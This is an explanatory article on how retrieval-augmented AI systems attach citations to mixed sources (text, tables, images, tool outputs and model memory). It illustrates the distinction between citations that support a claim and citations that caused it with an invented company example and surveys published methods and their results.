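# How retrieval-augmented systems attribute claims to mixed sources

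## What attribution means and where an answer's claims come from

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages for a question and adds them to the input of a language model, which then writes an answer. Many search assistants work this way, as do tools that answer questions about a user's own files. They often include citations so that a reader can open the source behind a statement. Researchers call this linking of statements to sources attribution, and the word covers two relations that are easy to confuse. A source can support a statement, which means that anyone who reads the source can confirm the statement there. A source can also have caused the statement, which means that the model would have written something else without it. Often both are true, but a model can also write a sentence from knowledge it gained in training and then cite a page that happens to agree.

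### How a RAG system produces a cited answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and converted each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content. To answer a question, the system converted the question into a vector too and looked for the chunks whose vectors matched it best. It then joined each of these chunks to the question and passed the pair to a language model, which wrote the answer. In the simpler of the two versions they tried, the probability of an answer y to a question x is roughly

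p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved chunks z. The first factor is the retriever's weight for a chunk. The second is the probability that the model writes y when it has that chunk in its input. Nothing in the formula forces the model to make use of the chunk: it can give y nearly the same probability whatever the chunk contains.

Later systems commonly put several passages into one prompt, the text that the model receives. For example, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) fetched 30 passages for each question, re-ranked them, and gave the best five to Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved passages.

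Developers have to extend a standard RAG system with a mechanism that refers back to the retrieved documents before it can cite them, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers in the area (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025). A system that cites therefore retrieves passages, places them in the prompt, generates an answer and cites its sources. The last step can go wrong even when the first three have gone well.

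### An example: Harrow Pumps

Suppose a user uploads the annual report of Harrow Pumps, an invented manufacturer, and asks how the firm is doing. The system's prompt then contains three sources. Source 1 is the text of the report, which gives revenue of 480 million euros for 2025. Source 2 is a table in the same report, which gives revenue of 400 million euros for 2024. Source 3 is a trade association's web page, which gives the industry's growth as 6% and the year the firm was founded as 1974. The system answers in five sentences.

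| Label | Sentence | Citation | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Revenue was 480 million euros. | Source 1 | The report's text |
| S2 | That is 20% more than in 2024. | Sources 1 and 2 | A calculation from the text and the table |
| S3 | The industry grew 6%. | Source 3 | The web page |
| S4 | The firm was founded in 1974. | Source 3 | The model's memory |
| S5 | It is outgrowing its industry, thanks to new export contracts. | Source 3 | A comparison across all three sources; no source mentions the contracts |

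The last column is possible only because the example is invented. A reader of a real answer sees only the sentences and the citations, and has to either trust the rest or investigate it.

### Where a claim can come from

The revenue figure in S1 comes directly from a file the user supplied, and the growth figure in S3 from a page the system retrieved. A source can be a table, as it is for Harrow's 2024 revenue, or a chart or scanned page. Systems that call tools add other kinds of source. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use tools to answer questions about pictures, where the evidence for a claim may be a region of an image, a retrieved snippet, a count of objects or a computed value. If the Harrow system had used a calculator to get the 20%, the calculator's output would also be a source.

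The 20% appears in none of the three sources, so it had to be derived: (480 − 400) / 400 = 0.20. *TROVE* (2025) sorts the ways a sentence can draw on a source into quotation (a full or partial copy), compression (a paraphrase or summary) and inference (a conclusion that follows from the source), with a remainder for cases such as contradiction. One sentence can relate to different sources in different ways. In *VisProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the three main types to answers about scientific documents. They linked the answers to 8,523 regions of text, tables and figures, and labelled about 77% of the regions quotation, 3% compression and 20% inference. Those shares depend on the questions the team chose, so they are a poor guide to how much ordinary answers infer, and they don't show how difficult each type is. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language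 models on links of the same three types and found that the models handled quotation well and inference badly. An inferred claim like S2 is also harder for the reader, who will search both sources for "20%" and not find it.

An answer's claims can also come from what the model learned in training. Lewis and colleagues called this parametric memory, because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their results show it contributing to answers that were meant to rest on documents. On a set of real user questions, their system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained it. Clues in the documents may have helped with some of those answers, so the figure is not a clean measure of memory.

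The second version of their system could weight the documents differently for each word it wrote. When it wrote a quiz question that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, the document with that title had a high weight at the word "Sun", and after that the weight was spread evenly over all the documents. The model apparently used the document to start the title and its memory to finish it. The same language model also completed the title without any retrieval when given only "The Sun".

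No one could trace where the claim about export contracts in S5 came from. The model may have picked up something about the firm in training, or it may have made up a plausible reason for growth. Yu and colleagues point out that a correct answer can come from proper tool use, memory, a lucky guess or unsupported inference. A log of the system's tool calls is not enough to tell which of these produced the answer.

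### Support: the "according to" test

A source supports a claim if the source, read by itself, backs the claim. Many researchers call this "groundedness". Support is a relation between texts, so judging it takes no knowledge of the model. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines it as Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Along with a sentence s, the system has to supply a set P of parts of some body of material, such as paragraphs of a web page or cells of a table. The sentence is attributable to P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s". The hearer interprets s as of a stated time, since the truth of a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on the year.

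Most sentences in an answer cannot be put through this test as they stand. For example, "That is 20% more than in 2024" is unclear without the sentence before it. The hearer must first restate it as "Harrow Pumps' revenue in 2025 was 20% higher than its revenue in 2024", which Rashkin and colleagues call an explicature, and then apply the test to that version. A sentence that nobody can restate with confidence fails the test, regardless of what is in the source.

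Several parts may jointly support a sentence, and the hearer may do arithmetic. One of their illustrations gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, with the claim that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must also know that these three films make up the trilogy, and people differ in their background knowledge. S2 is a milder case, because the report's text and table are enough together but not separately.

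In their own study, Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to fail an output if it slightly changed a detail or if any part of it was unsupported. That rule keeps the task simple, but it gives an answer like Harrow's, which is mostly supported by sources, the same mark as one that is entirely invented.

A claim can pass the test and still be false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging facts and left the quality of the source to other measures. If a misprint in the annual report had turned 460 million into 480 million, S1 would be false even though its source supported it. Wallat and colleagues likewise point out that an answer can be wrong despite having proper citations. A claim can also be true but unsupported, as the end of S5 would be if Harrow Pumps did win export contracts.

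### Provenance: what led the model to write the claim

The provenance of a claim is where it actually came from. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) observed that two research fields used the word "attribution" for different things, and discussed support and provenance together in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a claim. It compares only the contents of the claim and the source, by exact match, paraphrase or entailment (the claim follows from the source). The same sources would therefore corroborate a sentence no matter which model wrote it.

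Contributive attribution identifies sources that influenced the model, and its result holds only for that model. Worledge and colleagues define it counterfactually, by what the model would have written without the source. In their example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If it would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometres" without a certain document, then the document contributed on one of their measures, because the content of the answer changed. If it would have answered "3,475,000 metres", the document would not count on that measure, because only the wording changed.

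They had training data in mind, so "missing" meant retraining the model without the document, which is rarely practical for a large model. Testing a passage in the prompt takes much less computation, because the same model can be run again with the passage left out. Worledge and colleagues sketch this extension in an appendix. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) focuses on it under the name context attribution, which means estimating how much each passage in the input influenced the output.

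A source can contribute to a claim without supporting it, or support a claim without contributing to it. Suppose the model had misread the Harrow table and put the 2024 revenue at 40 million. No source would support that claim, but the table would have contributed to it, and a method that looks only for support would miss the table as the origin of the error. In S4, the trade association's page supports the founding year, but the model would still write 1974 if the page were removed.

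The counterfactual test can fail when a fact is in both the prompt and the model's memory, because the model may still make the claim after a passage it used is removed. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) change a fact in the passages instead of deleting them, and see which version the model repeats.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited source supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. A citation can therefore be correct but unfaithful if the document supports the claim but had no causal effect on it.

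The citation in S4 is of this latter sort, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalised because the model produced the claim from memory and then attached a source that supports it. In their example, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany. One document in its prompt states this fact, and another praises Berlin's night-life. If the model took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it answered from memory and then cited the first document because it supports the answer, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. The model might also cite the night-life document just because it contains the word "Berlin", and then the citation is wrong as well. The faithful answer and the correct but post-rationalised one look identical, so researchers need experiments to tell them apart.

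Faithfulness matters for the claims that a reader does not check. Anyone who opens source 3 will find 1974 there, whether or not the system used the page. But a reader who accepts S4 without checking, because the trade association is reliable, is in fact relying on the model's memory. If the association corrected the year on its page to 1976, a system that used the page would change its answer, while a system that answered from memory could keep writing 1974 with the same citation.

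Abbas and colleagues go further and say that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. That seems too strong, because a reliable page that agrees with a claim the model reached independently is still evidence for it. Their worry does apply when the model picks the one passage that agrees and ignores others that do not.

The literature does not use these words consistently. Many researchers, including Rashkin and colleagues, write "faithfulness" when they mean only support, and Wallat and colleagues note that citation correctness is also called answer faithfulness. The datasets behind *VisProve* and *GenProve* use "provenance" for links that people and language models assigned by comparing an answer with its sources, so the links record support. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 75% of the papers refer to citing, 62% to attributing and 13% to quoting, and some papers use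 more than one of these terms.

A separate difficulty with S5 is how much text its citation covers. Worledge and colleagues suggest splitting sentences into clauses that can stand alone, so that each can have its own sources. S5 splits into a claim about growth and a claim about its cause. The growth claim compares 20% with 6%, so it needs all three sources, but the citation names only the third. The claim that export contracts were the cause has no source. Both claims come before the same marker, so a reader cannot tell from it which parts are supported. An answer is partially grounded when its sources support some of its claims but not others.

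## How citations are attached to an answer

A reader who clicks the citation in S1 expects to reach the page of Harrow's annual report that gives the revenue. The system has to keep a record of that page from when it indexes the report until it displays the answer, and it can lose part of the record at each step. The system also has to choose a source for each claim, either while the model writes the claim or after the model finishes the answer.

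### From the index to the footnote

The system first splits each document into chunks, and a chunk is usually the smallest unit it can cite. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of the studies cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs and 12% cite sentences. A single sentence is quick to check, but it often depends on its neighbours. If one sentence of the report introduces Harrow's marine division and the next begins "Its revenue", the second sentence alone does not support a claim about the division.

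Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how chunk size affects citation quality in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* They gave four models long documents cut into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and compared only claims that cited about the same amount of text. A language model scored the citations on precision (the share of cited chunks that bear on the claim) and recall (how fully the chunks together support it). The best chunk size, usually four to eight sentences, scored 2–97% higher than single-sentence chunks, with a median of 40%. The answers were about as accurate either way. Part of the gain probably comes from the scoring, because a long chunk counts as relevant if any sentence in it is. But single-sentence citations also had a real problem, since the scoring model judged only 30–39% of them relevant where 8 to 15 were cited for a claim.

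The index has to store an identifier, a position such as a page number, and usually a title and date with each chunk. A chunk that reads "Revenue rose to 480 million euros" supports S1 only if other information connects it to Harrow Pumps and to 2025, and that information may be only on the report's cover. A developer can add the title to the prompt, but the model may then rely on text that its citation does not show. Anthropic's developer guide *Citations* describes a feature of the same name in which the model receives a document's title but cannot cite it.

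*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that some retrieval methods return summaries or extracted statements instead of pieces of the source. An identifier attached to a summary leads only to that summary, unless the system has also stored which source sentences the summary came from.

The system then numbers the passages in the prompt and keeps a table that connects each number to a stored identifier. The numbers hold only for that prompt, so if the software drops or reorders passages without updating the table, a citation that was right when the model wrote it will open the wrong page. The order of the passages can also affect which ones the model cites. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) gave two small models five documents for each biomedical question, and 81.8% of the citations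 went to the first two. They attribute this to models' known tendency to neglect material in the middle of a long prompt. Another possible reason is that the first two documents contained enough evidence, leaving little need to cite the rest.

A model usually marks a citation with a number in brackets. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2-Cite* that models learn in training to treat these marks as generic placeholders, so the connection between a number and its passage is weak. Models sometimes write a number that matches no passage. *C2-Cite* replaces the mark's internal representation with an average of the representations of the words in the passage, and trains the model to choose marks by comparing them with what it is writing. This improved citation quality on three question-answering datasets by an average of 5.8% over the best earlier method.

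Finally, the software turns the mark into a link. Programs designed for plain text have trouble with this step. Simon Willison found that the software library he develops for working with language models treated every response as a stream of text and had no place to store citations. A working link may still be of little use if it opens an 80-page report at page 1, or a web page that its owner has rewritten since the system indexed it.

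### Citing while writing

In the simplest method, the prompt contains the question, the numbered passages and an instruction to cite them. The model inserts citation marks as it writes, so a single pass produces a complete cited answer. For example, in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) told the model to use only the numbered sentences and to put at least one mark after every factual claim.

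Models do not always follow such instructions and sometimes leave claims uncited or pick the wrong source number. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that models cited least on yes/no questions, where they tended to give the answer first and start citing only after one or two sentences.

A citation written together with a claim does not necessarily show where the claim came from. The mark normally follows the sentence, so the model generates the citation number after the claim, and the citation can still be post-rationalised, as in S4.

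### Citing afterwards

A system can also add citations after the answer is written, by matching the answer to passages from the original prompt or a new search. It splits the answer into sentences or claims, scores each one against each passage, and attaches the passages with the best scores. The score can be a count of shared words, a similarity between vectors, or the output of an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. This method leaves the answer's wording unchanged and can add citations to sentences that the model left uncited.

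The matching step typically fails by choosing a passage that resembles the claim but does not support it. "The industry grew 6%" and "The industry shrank 6%" differ by one word, so a system that counts shared words could easily cite one for the other. The matching step also has no information about how the model produced the claim. If a new search finds a page that gives 1974 as the founding year, S4 gets a correct citation, but the citation cannot be faithful because the page was never in the model's input.

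Saxena and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets. ALCE contains general questions, LongBench-Cite contains questions about long documents, REASONS contains sentences from scientific papers that need a reference, and FEVER contains short claims to verify. Almost all the methods used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the results for plain retrieval and for a more elaborate method for each approach. The elaborate method for citing while writing has the model reason step by step, and the one for citing afterwards retrieves evidence repeatedly and verifies the citations.

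| Dataset | Method | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Retrieval | 0.319 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.620 |
| ALCE | Elaborate | 0.205 | 0.422 | 0.372 | 0.748 |
| LongBench-Cite | Retrieval | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.577 | 0.780 |
| LongBench-Cite | Elaborate | 0.121 | 0.115 | 0.652 | 0.782 |
| REASONS | Retrieval | 0.282 | 0.272 | 0.802 | 0.814 |
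| REASONS | Elaborate | 0.272 | 0.259 | 0.970 | 0.989 |
| FEVER | Retrieval | 0.769 | 0.671 | 0.702 | 0.754 |
| FEVER | Elaborate | 0.937 | 0.766 | 0.272 | 0.744 |

"Correctness" here means agreement with the dataset's own list of right citations, so a citation to a source that supports the claim counts as an error if the source isn't on the list. Coverage is the share of the listed citations that appear in the response. The paper defines recall in almost the same way, yet its recall figures are often far lower than its coverage figures, so it is unclear exactly what coverage measures.

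Adding citations afterwards gave higher coverage in all eight rows, but citing while writing gave higher correctness in six. Two annotators from a university library checked 100 responses for each combination of method and dataset. They found every claim backed by its cited sources in 78% of the responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. The rates of citations that were invented or pointed outside the reference collection were 37% and 41%, respectively.

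Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses. Their results support this for finding as many relevant sources as possible, but less strongly for accuracy. The human figures average over methods that did not all run on the same datasets. On ALCE, a version of citing afterwards with no retrieval reached a correctness of 0.881, more than double that of any other method, and Saxena and colleagues do not explain why. That version prompted the model to answer and insert citations in one response, so citing was hardly a separate second step.

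### Repairing citations

A system can also let the model cite while it writes and then correct the citations. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *CiteFix*, started from an audit of a commercial RAG product. For one of its models, about 80% of the facts that the cited source did not support were in another retrieved document. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the model took these facts from one document and cited another. That is plausible, but the model could also have known the facts already, since the audit shows only that another document contained them.

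CiteFix splits the answer at its citation marks, so that each piece of text goes with the marks that follow it. It then scores every retrieved document against the piece. If the model gave two citations, CiteFix replaces them with the two highest-scoring documents. One of the best scores was also one of the simplest:

score = 0.8 × word overlap with the claim + 0.2 × the document's retrieval score for the question

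Human auditors counted an answer as accurate if it scored at least 80% on each of five measures, including the share of facts that the cited sources supported. Using this formula to match claims to sources raised the model's accuracy by 15.5% relative to its starting point. A small model trained for the matching task raised it by 15.8% but took about 25 times as long per claim. Asking a language model to pick the source took even longer and raised accuracy by only 1.9%.

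These results come from 50 questions, and the paper gives only relative figures. In one case, the word-overlap formula made results worse, cutting a newer model's lead over the baseline from 21% without correction to 10.5%.

CiteFix keeps the number of citations the same, so it cannot mark a claim as unsupported. It would still assign a document to S5, perhaps one that happens to mention exports, which might make the unsupported explanation look better sourced.

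### Training a model to cite

Prompting depends on skills the model already has. Developers can instead train a model on examples of well-cited answers, or reward it for good citations. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes such a reward without human labels or a separate judge.

One method numbers every sentence of the source text, and the model follows each statement with the numbers of the sentences it cites. The reward depends on whether the cited sentences are necessary, meaning the statement becomes less probable when they are removed from the source text, and sufficient, meaning the statement stays probable when they are all the model has.

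necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The term log p(r | C) cancels when the two are added:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the model gives S1 a probability of 0.4 when it sees only source 1 and 0.01 when it sees everything except source 1. The reward for citing source 1 is log(0.4/0.01), or about 3.7. For the founding year in S4, which comes from the model's memory, the two probabilities might be 0.45 and 0.40. The reward for citing source 3 is only about 0.12, even though source 3 supports the claim. The reward thus measures a passage's influence on the model, so it is a form of context attribution.

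Chuang and colleagues had the model propose ten sets of citations for each statement and kept the set with the highest reward. They then trained the model on 2,000 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with the original citations and one with the improved ones, to prefer the improved version. After this training, the model could cite better without generating ten candidates for each statement.

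The improved citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn during training to cite more text instead of better text. To prevent this, the team added random nearby sentences to the original citations until both versions were equally long. Precision on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, was 82.3 with this correction and 62.9 without it.

The starting model had already learned to cite from 45,000 examples. It had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 73.8 on LongBench-Cite. Choosing among ten candidates alone raised the score to 77.5, further training alone raised it to 77.9, and the two together raised it to 79.1. The answers were as accurate as before.

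These scores come from an outside language model, GPT-4o, which judged whether the cited text supported the statement. Chuang and colleagues rewarded influence and found that support improved, which suggests that the two often go together when a model answers from a long document. They did not measure how many of the final citations were faithful. SelfCite also uses the reward only to compare citations for the same statement. The low reward for S4 could be a warning that the claim came from memory, but the system would still attach whichever citation scored best.

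Other teams reward support directly, especially for deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward in which a language model rates how well the cited snippets support each claim. A claim without a citation gets full marks if the model labels it as not needing one. The reward also includes the share of cited identifiers that match a stored snippet, so invented identifiers lower it. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) also require the cited facts to form a complete chain that leads to the final answer.

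In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), 60% of the citation reward depends on support and 40% on correct structure, so an answer with well-formed citations can earn up to 40% of the reward even if they support nothing. The judge may also rate a statement fully supported when the snippet backs only "most information" in it. This training does little to discourage small unsupported additions like the one in S5.

### Returning exact quotations

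A numbered citation identifies the source, and a quotation also helps the reader find the relevant passage in it. But models make mistakes when they copy text. Yeginbergen and colleagues asked two small models to follow every claim with a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation, and the quotations were often off by a few words.

They tried two remedies. The first allows the model, when writing a quotation, to choose only words that continue a passage of the source. The second lets the model write freely, then replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar text in the cited document if the two share enough words. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the first remedy raised one model's match with the reference quotations from 12.8 to 55.1, and the second raised it to 61.9. But on biomedical questions, the second remedy lowered the other model's score from 28.8 to 20.9.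 With strict formats, around 40% of attempts on ASQA still failed after several retries, and the system declined to answer.

Anthropic's Citations feature avoids the copying problem by having the model point to text. A developer supplies plain text, a PDF or ready-made blocks, and the system splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. The model marks its citations in a standard internal format, which the software converts into the quoted text and its location. The location is a character range for plain text, a page range for a PDF and a block range for ready-made blocks. Anthropic has advised developers of RAG systems to put each retrieved chunk in its own plain-text document if they want citations to single sentences.

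If S1 came from such a system, the reader would see the sentence from the annual report beside the claim and could check it in seconds. The feature does not handle everything in the Harrow example, though, because it cannot cite images, including scanned pages without extractable text. Anthropic also warns that a request to extract particular values may return some without citations.

When Anthropic (2025) launched the feature, it reported that recall was up to 15% better than with most systems developers had built themselves. Chuang and colleagues tested it independently, with a Claude model from October 2024, and measured an F1 of 81.3 on LongBench-Cite, slightly above the 79.1 of SelfCite, which probably used a much smaller model. On HotpotQA, its precision was 94.1 but its recall was only 61.9, which means that the exact quotations were nearly all relevant but often failed to support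 the whole statement. An exact quotation, like a citation number, also doesn't indicate provenance.

### When the system compresses its passages

All these methods assume that the passages in the prompt are excerpts from the original sources. Some systems shorten the passages first to save computation. If a system summarises them, the model cites the summary, and the reader may have no way to trace it back to the source.

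*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) measured how much support this loses. The study used 944 ASQA questions with five retrieved passages each. Several compressors shortened the passages, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered from each compressor's output with numbered citations. One compressor wrote summaries about 8% as long as the original text. An entailment model then checked the citations twice, first against the summaries and then against the original passages.

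The second check was difficult because the summaries contained no record of their sources. For each piece of a summary, Mody picked the ten source sentences with the most similar wording and kept those that the entailment model classified as sufficient to support the piece. A citation counted as wrong if this search found no supporting sentences.

Citation precision was 0.86 against the summaries but only 0.12 against the original sentences. In one case, the model wrote that Virginia has 34 state parks and cited a summary with the same number. The citation was correct when checked against the summary, but nothing connected the summary to a source. Mody calls this "attribution laundering", because agreement with machine-written text is mistaken for support from a source.

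The score of 0.12 is more fairly compared with the 0.51 that uncompressed passages scored on the same test than with a perfect score, so it does not mean that 88% of the citations were false. The search also required a single sentence to support each piece of a summary, although a good summary often combines several. The same entailment model chose the source sentences and scored the citations, so its errors could affect both steps. When Mody rescored 100 of the questions with a second entailment model, the gap was similar, at 0.78 against 0.13. Without human judgements to compare, the size of the gap remains uncertain, but it was large with both models.

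A compressor that selects whole sentences and keeps their identifiers avoids the problem. When it cut passages to about a quarter of their original length, citation precision was 0.49, close to the 0.51 for full passages. However, the share of expected short answers that appeared in the generated answers fell from 0.34 to 0.26.

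## Citing tables, images, tool results and the model's own knowledge

A sentence identifier is enough to trace S1, because one sentence of the annual report gives Harrow's revenue for 2025. Tracing S2 requires a sentence, a table and a calculation, and no single identifier covers all three. The reader also needs different help with each kind of source. A number in a table means little without its headers, a picture has to be interpreted, and a calculator's output means little without the input.

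### Tables: a cell, its headers and a calculation

The 2024 revenue behind S2 is in a table cell that contains only "400". To interpret that cell, a reader needs the row header "Revenue", the column header "2024" and the unit, which many tables give only once, in a caption. The figure must also measure the same thing as the 2025 revenue in the report's text. If the table leaves out a division that the text includes, the growth rate will be wrong even though the arithmetic is right. Any footnote about the division is therefore part of the evidence too.

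A complete citation for S2 would therefore point to the sentence and to the cell with its headers and unit, and show the calculation. *VisProve* is an attempt to produce most of this automatically. Wei and colleagues gave a model images of every page of a scientific document and trained it to return an answer with a list of evidence. Each item has a page number, a section title, the coordinates of a box on the page and a type of support (quotation, compression or inference). For S2, the list would include one box around the sentence and another around part of the table, both marked as inference.

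Wei and colleagues' dataset has 3,941 questions about 1,612 documents. About 64% of the questions have evidence in more than one region, and 29% have evidence in a figure or table. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the answers and evidence lists, then added two components that run while the model writes. One estimates where the evidence is and feeds the visual details of that area back to the model. The other estimates the type of support and feeds that back too.

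On 409 test questions, the components raised the score for finding the right section from 46.0 to 53.2 out of 100, but the score for finding the right page stayed at about 75.7. The strictest score, which requires the right page, section, region and type of support, rose only from 3.5 to 5.5. Locating the region seems to cause most of the difficulty. Even when the model named exactly the right pages, its score for regions was 9.7, and a related score that also considers the type of support was 9.2. The type is fairly easy to guess, since most regions in the dataset are quotations.

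These low scores partly reflect strict marking, because a region the annotators did not choose may support the answer just as well. The commercial models in the comparison were all small, so larger ones might do better. But some errors would clearly mislead a reader. In one case, the model read a chart correctly but cited the prose next to it. *VisProve* also attaches its evidence to the answer as a whole. For the Harrow answer, it would return one list of boxes for all five sentences, and the reader would have to work out which boxes supported S2.

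### Images: a region and a reading of it

Suppose the report showed the 2024 revenue only as a bar in a chart. The evidence would then depend on someone's estimate of the bar's height against the axis. One reader might see 395 million euros and another 405 million, which would put the growth at 21.5% or 18.5%, respectively. A citation to the chart identifies the source but not the value the model read from it.

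In *MAVIS*, Song, Park and Kim (2026) tested how well models cite images alongside text. They collected 157,000 question-and-answer pairs, covering about 81,000 questions, from Reddit posts with a picture, and left out questions that a language model could answer without the picture. Human annotators checked the 1,000 pairs used for testing. For each question, a model received five retrieved documents (text passages, images or a mixture) and wrote an answer with numbered citations. GPT-4.1 then scored the support for each sentence as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none).

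recall = average over sentences of the support from all cited documents together

precision = average over sentences of the mean support from each cited document alone

These definitions penalize claims that combine sources. Together, the text and the table fully support S2, so its recall is 1. Each alone supports it only partly, so its precision might be 0.5, even though both citations are necessary.

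Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had combined scores of 67–79% with text alone, 17–53% with images alone and 62–75% with both. Leaving out the images would improve the citations but often make the answers worse. For example, GPT-4o scored 44.4% for informativeness with both kinds of document and 37.0% with text alone.

Combining images and text reduced the precision of image citations much more than that of text citations. The precision of image citations averaged 46.9% when the models had only images and 26.8% when they also had text. The precision of text citations fell from 75.2% to 71.9%. The models also cited a smaller share of the images. In one experiment with GPT-4o, adding a single text passage to five images cut the share of images cited from 58% to 26%.

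Song and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model write down the facts in each document before it saw the question or the user's picture. The precision of image citations rose from 26.8% to 56.0%. They think the question biases the model's reading of an image towards whatever would make a plausible answer. They scored the citations against the original images rather than the model's notes, so the problem Mody found with summaries doesn't explain the gain. Overall citation scores rose less, from 62.1% to 66.4% for GPT-4o and from 74.7% to 75.1% for Claude, probably because the models cited few images. All four models are now old, and newer ones may read images better.

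In *MAVIS*, the model only has to choose among a few documents, and it cites each image as a whole. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MULTATTNATTRIB* that real documents are harder because a system has to search a long file and decide whether the evidence is text, an image or both. They built a test of 2,285 questions about 49 long PDFs, and 37% of the questions need both text and an image. Their method picks sources by measuring which parts of the document the model attends to. On one open model, it was the only method to score above 0.58 out of 1 on each of the text, image and combined questions. But it returns exactly one text passage per answer, so if Harrow's table were stored as text, the method could not cite both the sentence and the table for S2.

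### Tool results: the call and its output

A tool result has no page to open, so a reader checking it needs both the output and the call (the tool and the input the model gave it). For example, a calculator's output of 0.2 supports S2 only if the input was (480 − 400) / 400.

In *TRACER*, Yu and colleagues trained a model to attach a record of its tool results to every sentence of an answer. The model answers questions about pictures, and its tools can describe a picture, read text in it, locate or count objects, search the web and calculate. It builds each item in the record in three steps:

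1. It gives the tool identifier, such as OCR_2, which combines the tool's name with a number for the call.
2. It copies the source text, which must match part of that call's output character for character.
3. It states the relation between the source text and the sentence: quotation, compression or inference.

A record for S2 in this format might look as follows, with invented tool names.

| Tool identifier | Source text | Relation |
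|---|---|---|
| ReadText_1 | revenue of 480 million euros | Inference |
| ReadTable_2 | Revenue, 2024, million euros: 400 | Inference |
| Calculator_3 | 0.2 | Inference |

With only the last row, the record would show that the model had done a calculation but not where the numbers came from.

Ordinary software can check that a call exists and that the source text appears in its output, so only the relation needs judgement. The identifiers need one consistent rule, but the paper's instructions differ. In the prompt for writing records, a call's number is its position among all calls, while the prompt for checking records counts only calls to the same tool, so Calculator_3 would be the third use of the calculator.

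During training, the model earned this reward:

reward = correct × traceable × (1 + 0.5 × share of tool calls cited)

"Correct" and "traceable" are each 0 or 1, so a single invalid record item reduces the reward to zero. In one example, the model was asked when a manufacturer shown in a picture first entered motorcycle racing. It described the picture, read the text in it and searched the web. Its record cited the description for the manufacturer's name and the search for the date, but not the text reading. A correct answer with a valid record that cites two of three calls earns about 1.33. After further training, the model skipped the text reading, and the same answer would earn 1.5.

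On 2,550 test questions, the final model answered 78.2% correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 93.6% of its records fully valid. A version trained to use the tools without keeping records answered 70.9% correctly and made 4,949 calls, compared with 3,486 for the final model. Adding records to the same kind of training raised accuracy to 73.6%, and a further stage of training with the reward raised it to 78.2%.

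If the two percentages for the final model cover the same questions, at least 15% of its answers were wrong but had valid records. For example, the picture-describing tool can misread an image, and the model can then copy the misreading exactly. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that a valid record does not prove that the model used the evidence. The model that wrote the training examples had the correct answer in its prompt, so the records in those examples are explanations of a known answer.

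### The model's own knowledge

S4 cites source 3, so readers can't tell that the founding year came from the model's memory. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lets the model cite its own knowledge instead.

In the RAEL format, the model first reviews the documents and its own knowledge. It then lists its references, each either an extract from a document or a statement from memory with a confidence score. Finally, it writes an answer that cites these references. In one example, the question is to name the capital of the country where governments signed the Treaty on European Union. The model cites a document for the signing in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, and cites its own memory, with a confidence of 0.8, for Amsterdam being the Dutch capital.

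To teach the model suitable confidence scores, Shen and colleagues had it write several passages from memory and used the fraction containing the right answer as the score, so four out of five would give 0.8. They also trained it on well-cited answers. On questions that Llama-3.1-70B could answer from memory but not from the retrieved documents, this training raised its accuracy to 75.6%, compared with 57.3% when a prompt only described the format.

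An entailment model judged that the references backed 89.8% of the sentences that cited memory, but only 62.0% of those that cited a document. When the answering model cites memory, it writes both the sentence and the statement it cites, so the two can easily agree even if both are wrong. The higher percentage therefore doesn't mean that memory is the better source.

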